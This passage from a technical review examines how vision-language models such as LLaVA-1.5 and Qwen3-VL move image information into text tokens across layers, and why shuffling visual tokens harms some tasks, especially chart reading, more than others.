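| Pixtral-12B | 51.2% | 5.1% | 87.5% |

The first two columns average over all layers, including late ones where replacing visual tokens has no effect, while the last column gives the best layer, so comparing them can't show which intervention is stronger. The low figures for objects and strips agree with the finding by Kelly Cui's team that location is spread over many visual tokens. Pixtral has the lowest figure, and exchanging strips in that model worked only in some of the middle layers.

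As expected, interventions were most effective on the visual tokens in early layers, the object words in middle layers, and the last position in late layers.

Language models seem to have much of this mechanism before they are trained on images. Song and colleagues also described the same scenes in words and gave the descriptions to text-only backbones corresponding to the three models. Editing the location codes on the object words reversed between 46% and 65% of the answers. Training on images may therefore only have to supply locations in a form that the language model can already use.

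A location code on a word does not always affect the answer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, edited spatial directions in ten vision-language models and found that the edits affected answers only from the middle layers onward. When the prompt asked for reasoning in text first, editing an object's word no longer changed the immediate prediction in most models. The effect could reappear later, at the last position before the answer or when the model produced the answer itself.

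### Patching between an image and its mirror image

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of images to make the states in text positions conflict with the visual tokens. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and used three tasks: recognition (what an object is), relations (where one object is relative to another) and localization (where an object is in the image). For relations and localization in photographs, the second image was a mirror image of the first. For recognition, it showed a different object.

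The researchers ran the model on the first image but, in every layer, replaced the states of all the question's text tokens with those from a run on the second image. The visual tokens and the question's tokens then indicated different answers. The last position, which they did not patch, determined the prediction.

| Task | Images | Answer followed the question's tokens | Answer followed the visual tokens |
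|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | Synthetic | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Relations | Photographs | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Localization | Synthetic | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Localization | Photographs | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 3.3% | 96.7% |

For spatial relations, Qwen3-VL-4B reads its answer almost entirely from the question's tokens. In layer-by-layer patching, replacing the visual tokens changed the answer in early layers, but after the middle layers only replacing the text tokens did. This is early absorption in the strict sense, because the visual tokens are still present but the model no longer uses them for the answer.

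### When late layers still read the image

Object recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B is the clearest counterexample to early absorption. Replacing the visual tokens changed the answer even in late layers, while replacing the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. The last position therefore read the object's identity directly from the visual tokens. The model also located objects this way in synthetic images with a single shape, but not in photographs, perhaps because in photographs it first has to find the right object among several. Salazar and colleagues repeated the main tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL3.5-4B and larger Qwen3-VL models, and report that the findings generalize.

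Recognition also relied much more on the text tokens when the prompt listed the possible answers. This may explain part of the disagreement with Zhi Zhang and colleagues, who found hardly any direct reading from the image. Three of their six question types name the options, as in "bed or door".

Salazar and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-4B on an image of random noise and replaced only the text states with those from a run on the real image. The model still recognized the object in 100% of the synthetic images and 82% of the photographs. The question's tokens therefore contain enough information to identify the object, although the model normally relies on the visual tokens instead.

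Blocking the last position from attending to the image in every layer changed Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by less than 4 points on every task. The patching results suggest that the model does read the image directly, but relies on the text when it loses that access. Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 34.9 points on relations in photographs, compared with 2.7 points on recognition.

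The same caution applies to removing visual tokens. Lin and colleagues' results show that LLaVA-1.5's text positions hold enough information by layer 16 to answer MME's questions, but the intact model may still use the image after that layer.

*FlowMM* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention between image and text is low in the shallow layers, and the two are combined in deeper ones. This evidence comes only from attention scores averaged over heads, but it is a reason not to assume that every model has the early stage found in LLaVA.

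Most of the experiments above also look at a single word, so their results may not apply to longer answers. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B still needed the image in its later layers for longer answers on mathematics and logic.

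## Which parts of early absorption could make order matter little

By layer 16 of 32, the text positions in LLaVA-1.5 hold enough image information to answer many questions without the visual tokens. The model also loses little accuracy on photographs when its visual tokens are shuffled. Early absorption could explain part of this tolerance for shuffling, because the visual tokens then have fewer layers in which to influence one another in the wrong order. But a model can absorb image information early and still get every object's location wrong, so tolerance also depends on how the model determines location.

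### How a shuffle reaches the text

In one head of one layer, the image adds this sum to a text token's state:

u = Σ_p a_p W x_p.

As before, a_p is the attention the text token gives to patch p and x_p is the patch's state, here after normalization. W combines the value and output maps. If a shuffle changes the weights to a′_p and the states to x′_p, the image's contribution changes by

Δu = Σ_p (a′_p − a_p) W x_p + Σ_p a′_p W (x′_p − x_p).

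The term containing a′_p − a_p comes from changes in attention, and the term containing x′_p − x_p comes from visual tokens that have exchanged information with different predecessors.

A shuffle should therefore do little harm if each visual token carries its own location in the image, content outweighs position in the attention scores, and the visual tokens undergo little order-dependent change before the text tokens have absorbed their information. The first condition isn't needed for questions about what is in the image rather than where it is. These three conditions are an inference from the equation, and no study appears to have measured all of them in one model.

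### Whether tokens carry their own place

Visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 carry usable location information, since mirroring the encoder's position codes reversed most left-right answers. The backbone's position ids seem to matter more when that information is missing. After Enhao Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's column code from InternVL3-2B, mirroring the ids within each row changed 20.5% of the remaining geometry-consistent answers, compared with 2.5% when the code was intact. However, the model was already near chance once the code was removed.

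LLaVA's visual tokens carry less information about their position. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict each visual token's row and column at every layer. Position was easy to decode early in the vision encoder but largely gone by its last layers. In the language model backbone, decoding accuracy started low, rose quickly, and peaked around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B, layer 13 in LLaVA-13B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B.

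The backbone apparently rebuilds the grid. After the projector, the four corners of the image were still easy to identify, and the classifiers did better on tokens next to the breaks between rows. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* suggests that the backbone can infer roughly where each row ends from the corners alone. In a 24-by-24 grid, for example, the top-left and top-right corners are 23 positions apart, which gives the row length.

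A shuffle would destroy that clue, because the corner tokens would land at random distances from one another. If LLaVA depends on this reconstruction, its middle layers should either fail to recover the grid after a shuffle or assign patches to their new places. Applying a classifier trained on ordered tokens to shuffled ones would show which of these happens. The result could also help explain why shuffling lowers LLaVA-1.5's score so much on Qi and colleagues' 2DS benchmark.

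Frame order in video is a clearer case of tokens that don't encode their own position. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) trained probes on five Qwen and Molmo models to identify which frame a state came from. Accuracy was at or near chance when the tokens entered the backbone and rose through the middle layers. When the pixels were correct but the position ids were shuffled, accuracy fell to chance in the Molmo models, and only a weak signal remained in the Qwen models. Because the probes were trained on normally ordered input, a low score could also mean that the models encoded an order but assigned it to the wrong frames. Either way, the models get frame order largely from the backbone's position ids, and tolerance for shuffled patches within a picture need not extend to shuffled frames.

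Another limit of encoders that mark position only by rotation is that they cannot record position in a uniform image. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) points out that such an image enters Qwen2.5-VL's backbone as many copies of one vector, because averaging identical patches gives the same result whatever the attention weights. Encoders with learned position vectors, such as Gemma-3's, give each patch of the same image a different vector. The limit should rarely matter in practice, because a real photograph varies enough for the rotations to affect the patch vectors.

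### How far content outweighs position

Some evidence on attention scores comes from text. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, studied how content and distance combine in a Llama model that uses RoPE. For a query q, a key k and a distance δ, the score was close to a sum,

score ≈ f(q, δ) + g(q, k),

where f depends on distance but not on what the key contains, and g depends on the key but not on distance. Scores reconstructed this way had a correlation of 0.959 with the real ones. RoPE does not force this result, since it could make the effect of distance different for every key. Han and Ji trace it to a few slowly rotating pairs of numbers in which the keys are large and nearly constant, a pattern they did not find in randomly initialized models.

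Han and Ji also disturbed order inside the attention layers. The model normally scored 42.5% on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers. When they shuffled 5% of the keys in every layer, moving each by at most five places, it scored 42.0%. Shuffling half the keys lowered the score to 35.1%. Changing the position ids of half the keys, again by at most five places, lowered it to 37.2%.

These disturbances are much milder than putting 576 visual tokens in random order, and the model reads only text. An additive score supports the simple picture of attention in which position raises or lowers a score set by content, but it doesn't show that content has the larger effect.

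If so, the size of the relevant object matters. Suppose a shuffle randomly adds 0.5 or −0.5 to each patch's score. Before the softmax normalizes the weights, this multiplies the patch's weight by 1.65 or 0.61, which is 46% above or below the average of the two. For an object that covers 50 patches, many of these errors cancel out, and the combined weight typically varies by about 6.5%. For a digit that fits in one patch, the weight varies by the full 46%. Even in the same attention head, position may therefore matter little for a question about a dog but a lot for a question about a number on an axis.

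### What early reading contributes

Finishing absorption early limits how far the visual tokens can drift from their normal states before the text tokens read them. In a rough model, the wrong order makes each layer shift every visual token by a small amount ε. If the shifts all point the same way, a token entering layer ℓ is off by (ℓ − 1)ε. A text token that reads evenly from layers 1 to 16 then takes in an average error of 7.5ε, compared with 15.5ε if it reads from all 32 layers. If the shifts point in unrelated directions, their total grows with the square root of depth, and the averages are about 2.5ε and 3.7ε.

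Early reading thus reduces the error by a third to a half in this model, which is useful but not dramatic. The size of ε matters more. It could stay small if visual tokens have large norms, or if many different patches in the context supply the same information.

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) let the image skip the first layers of several models. When it skipped the first six, the models kept more than 90% of their normal performance, averaged over six tasks. Performance fell to chance only when the image skipped about half the network. Together with attention knockouts, these results indicate that most of the transfer from image to text happens in the intermediate layers, so "early" absorption should not be taken to mean absorption in the first few layers.

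If visual tokens can skip six layers with almost no loss in performance, then shuffling them in those layers disturbs updates the model mostly doesn't need. This is only suggestive, because a disturbed update could do more damage than a missing one.

Early absorption also helps by storing the result in the question's tokens, which keep their places and position ids when the visual tokens are shuffled. Once the words "cup" and "plate" hold the locations of the two objects, the model can compare those words in their usual order.

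In LLaVA, though, a visual token's location is easiest to decode around layer 12, so text tokens that draw on visual tokens long before then could get less information about the layout. Text tokens that do so in the middle layers can use the grid the model has rebuilt, but a shuffle may have corrupted it.

### Why early reading is not enough

A model could read the entire image in its first layer and work out each object's column from its position id. Suppose a cup is in column 3 and a plate is in column 20. If a shuffle swaps them, the model attaches column 20 to the word "cup" and column 3 to the word "plate", then answers that the cup is to the right of the plate. This answer is wrong even though no error has built up in the visual tokens and the text tokens are in their normal order.

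Something like this seems to happen in LLaVA-1.5 when it has to draw a box around an object. Chien and colleagues found that wrong position ids ruined its boxes but barely affected its answers to general questions. So although LLaVA-1.5 reads most of what it needs for MME by layer 16, it still depends on correct ids for some tasks. Nobody appears to have measured at which layers it reads the image for box coordinates, so late reading could also contribute to these failures.

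Early reading may not be necessary for tolerance either. Kelly Cui and colleagues studied how Qwen2-VL-7B names the colour of a square next to another square. They replaced the state at the last position, one layer at a time, with its state from a run on a different image and question. Up to layer 19 of 28, the replacement had no effect. In layers 20 to 22, it made the model choose the square in the original image that was in the same place in the row as the other run's answer. From layer 23 onward, the model gave the other run's colour.

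The last position therefore first holds which square to look for, and gets the colour only near the end of the network. Swapping strips of visual tokens could still change the answer as late as layer 24, so the model was still using those tokens at that depth. But it found the squares from locations stored in the tokens rather than from the tokens' places in the sequence. If that account is right, shuffling the tokens should do little harm here.

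### What a text-only training loss can teach

Lee and colleagues attribute the tolerance to a training signal that comes mainly from the text of the answer. For an image X_V, a prompt X_T and an answer y_1, y_2, and so on, training minimizes

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | X_V, X_T, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

The proposal is plausible because the model is conditioned on the image but never trained to predict it, so training may do less to teach the backbone the order of patches than the order of words.

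But this loss cannot train a model to tolerate shuffling. LLaVA-1.5 sees its visual tokens in only one order during training, so an attention head that relies on that order does not increase the loss. Using order also lowers the loss whenever an answer depends on layout. For example, MiniGPTv2 learned to produce box coordinates as text, but it failed almost completely at this when its visual tokens arrived in the wrong order.

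The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that training on text does little to make the backbone use token order unless the answers require exact layout and the visual tokens do not already supply that layout. On this view, the training questions and the encoder matter more than whether the loss falls on text. This would also explain why LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, which were trained on charts, depend on token order when reading them. This explanation is an inference from the pattern of results.

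One test of the original proposal would be to train a model to track the arrangement of an image and then shuffle its tokens. *Directed-Tokens* (2025) comes close with a pre-training task in which the model must identify how an image's patches were rearranged. A learned token placed after the image and the instruction collects the information for this prediction. If the text-only loss makes order unimportant, a token shuffle should hurt a model trained with this task more than one trained without it. The comparison would be imperfect because the task rearranges the patches before the encoder, and the model could solve it by matching the patches' content.

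### Predictions about reading depth

If errors accumulate in the visual tokens, a shuffle should do more harm to tasks that need the image in deeper layers. Tasks do differ in how deep they need it. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) removed all visual tokens from Qwen2.5-VL-7B at different layers. Accuracy on ScienceQA, MME and POPE was highest with removal at layer 20. On the text-reading benchmarks OCRBench and TextVQA, it was highest with removal at about layer 27, close to the end of the network. Qiong Wu and colleagues found the same contrast between ScienceQA and TextVQA in LLaVA-1.5, and Lin and colleagues note that complex tasks may need the image in more layers.

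Document tasks provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) found that probes generally decoded the answer to a document question better from the last token's state in upper layers than in lower ones. This does not show when the model read the page, because other text tokens could already have held the answer in lower layers.

So far, the losses from shuffling only partly match how many layers a task needs the image for. POPE and ScienceQA need it for fewer layers, and LLaVA-1.5 loses almost nothing on them after a shuffle. But the main shuffling experiments did not include OCRBench or TextVQA, and tasks that need the image for more layers also tend to involve small details. Shuffling the coloured squares in Qwen2-VL-7B would help separate depth from detail, because the model reads the squares late even though they are simple. Shuffling should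 reduce accuracy on them if depth is the problem, but hardly affect it if fine detail is.

A more direct test would shuffle the visual tokens in some layers and restore their order in the rest, which could be done by changing the position ids, the causal mask or both. In LLaVA-1.5, shuffling only in layers 17 to 32 should not lower the MME score, since removing the visual tokens from those layers did not lower it.

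The earlier layers would be more informative. If shuffling the mask in layers 1 to 8 lowered accuracy, the likely cause would be disrupted information exchange between visual tokens, because the mask does not limit what the question can attend to. If changing the ids in layers 9 to 16 lowered accuracy, the text tokens could be attending to the wrong patches, or the visual tokens could be rebuilding the wrong grid. Blocking attention between visual tokens in those layers, in both the ordered and the shuffled runs, would help distinguish the two.

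No published study appears to have shuffled visual tokens or their ids in chosen layers of the backbone. Han and Ji came close in a text model, but they disturbed every layer at once. Kelly Cui and colleagues worked layer by layer, but they exchanged the tokens' contents and kept their order the same. Enhao Cui and colleagues limited some of their position edits to chosen layers, but only in the vision encoder.

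### Three explanations of the chart losses

LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision each lost more than 30 points on ChartQA when their visual tokens were shuffled, more than on any other benchmark. Late reading, small text and the division of images into tiles could each explain the loss.

Late reading seems the weakest explanation on its own. In the rough model of accumulating errors, reading the image through the whole network instead of only the first half at most doubles the error. LLaVA-NeXT lost almost nothing on benchmarks without charts or mathematical figures, so doubling that small disturbance would produce the chart loss only if it pushed many answers past the threshold where they become wrong. No published work measures how long either model needs the image on ChartQA.

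Several things could explain a large loss of accuracy on small text. To tell 17 from 71, a model has to identify which of two neighbouring digits comes first, and a rough location may not be enough for that. Random changes in attention do not average out over a single patch, and shuffling also disrupts the exchange of information between patches of the same number.

In some models, the encoder could still supply the order of letters. When Enhao Cui and colleagues mirrored the encoder's columns, the Qwen and InternVL models often began reading a word from its end. A token shuffle might therefore disrupt small text less in those models than in LLaVA.

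Shuffling lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score on AI2D, a benchmark of labelled science diagrams, by less than 6 points and did not lower LLaVA-NeXT's. AI2D may be a weak comparison for charts, though, because many of its questions can perhaps be answered without reading the labels. Lee and colleagues found that models could still answer some of them with 50% to 70% of the patches blacked out, possibly because the questions are multiple-choice. LLaVA-NeXT's scores on both AI2D and SQA-IMG were also identical to two decimal places before and after shuffling, which is surprising if the model was using the image at all closely.

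Tiles could cause losses when tokens are shuffled because the encoder's position codes repeat across tiles. LLaVA-NeXT accepts images of up to 1,344 by 336 pixels, or four tiles side by side. With the thumbnail of the whole image, up to five tokens can have the same encoder position code. If a shuffle mixes the tiles, the model could match a bar in a chart with a label from another part of the chart.

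It is unclear whether this happened in the experiment. Lee and colleagues don't say whether their random permutation of the visual tokens mixed the tiles. They also give LLaVA-OneVision's token count as 729, which is the number for a single 384-by-384-pixel view. If the model received only that view, there were no tiles to mix up, and repeated codes could not explain its 35-point loss. In InternVL3-2B, swapping two tiles lowered left-right accuracy by less than 4 points, although reading charts may depend much more on knowing which tile is which.

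Small text that needs exact positions is therefore the most likely main cause, and tile confusion may add to it in LLaVA-NeXT. The evidence is indirect, and two fairly simple experiments could overturn this judgement. One would shuffle tokens only within each tile, which keeps the tiles distinct, and the other would swap whole tiles, which keeps the text inside them intact. If the tokens inside a tile carry precise enough locations and the problem is tile identity, only the whole-tile swap should cause a large loss. If the problem is small text, shuffling within tiles should cause most of the loss, even when the model receives the chart as a single view.
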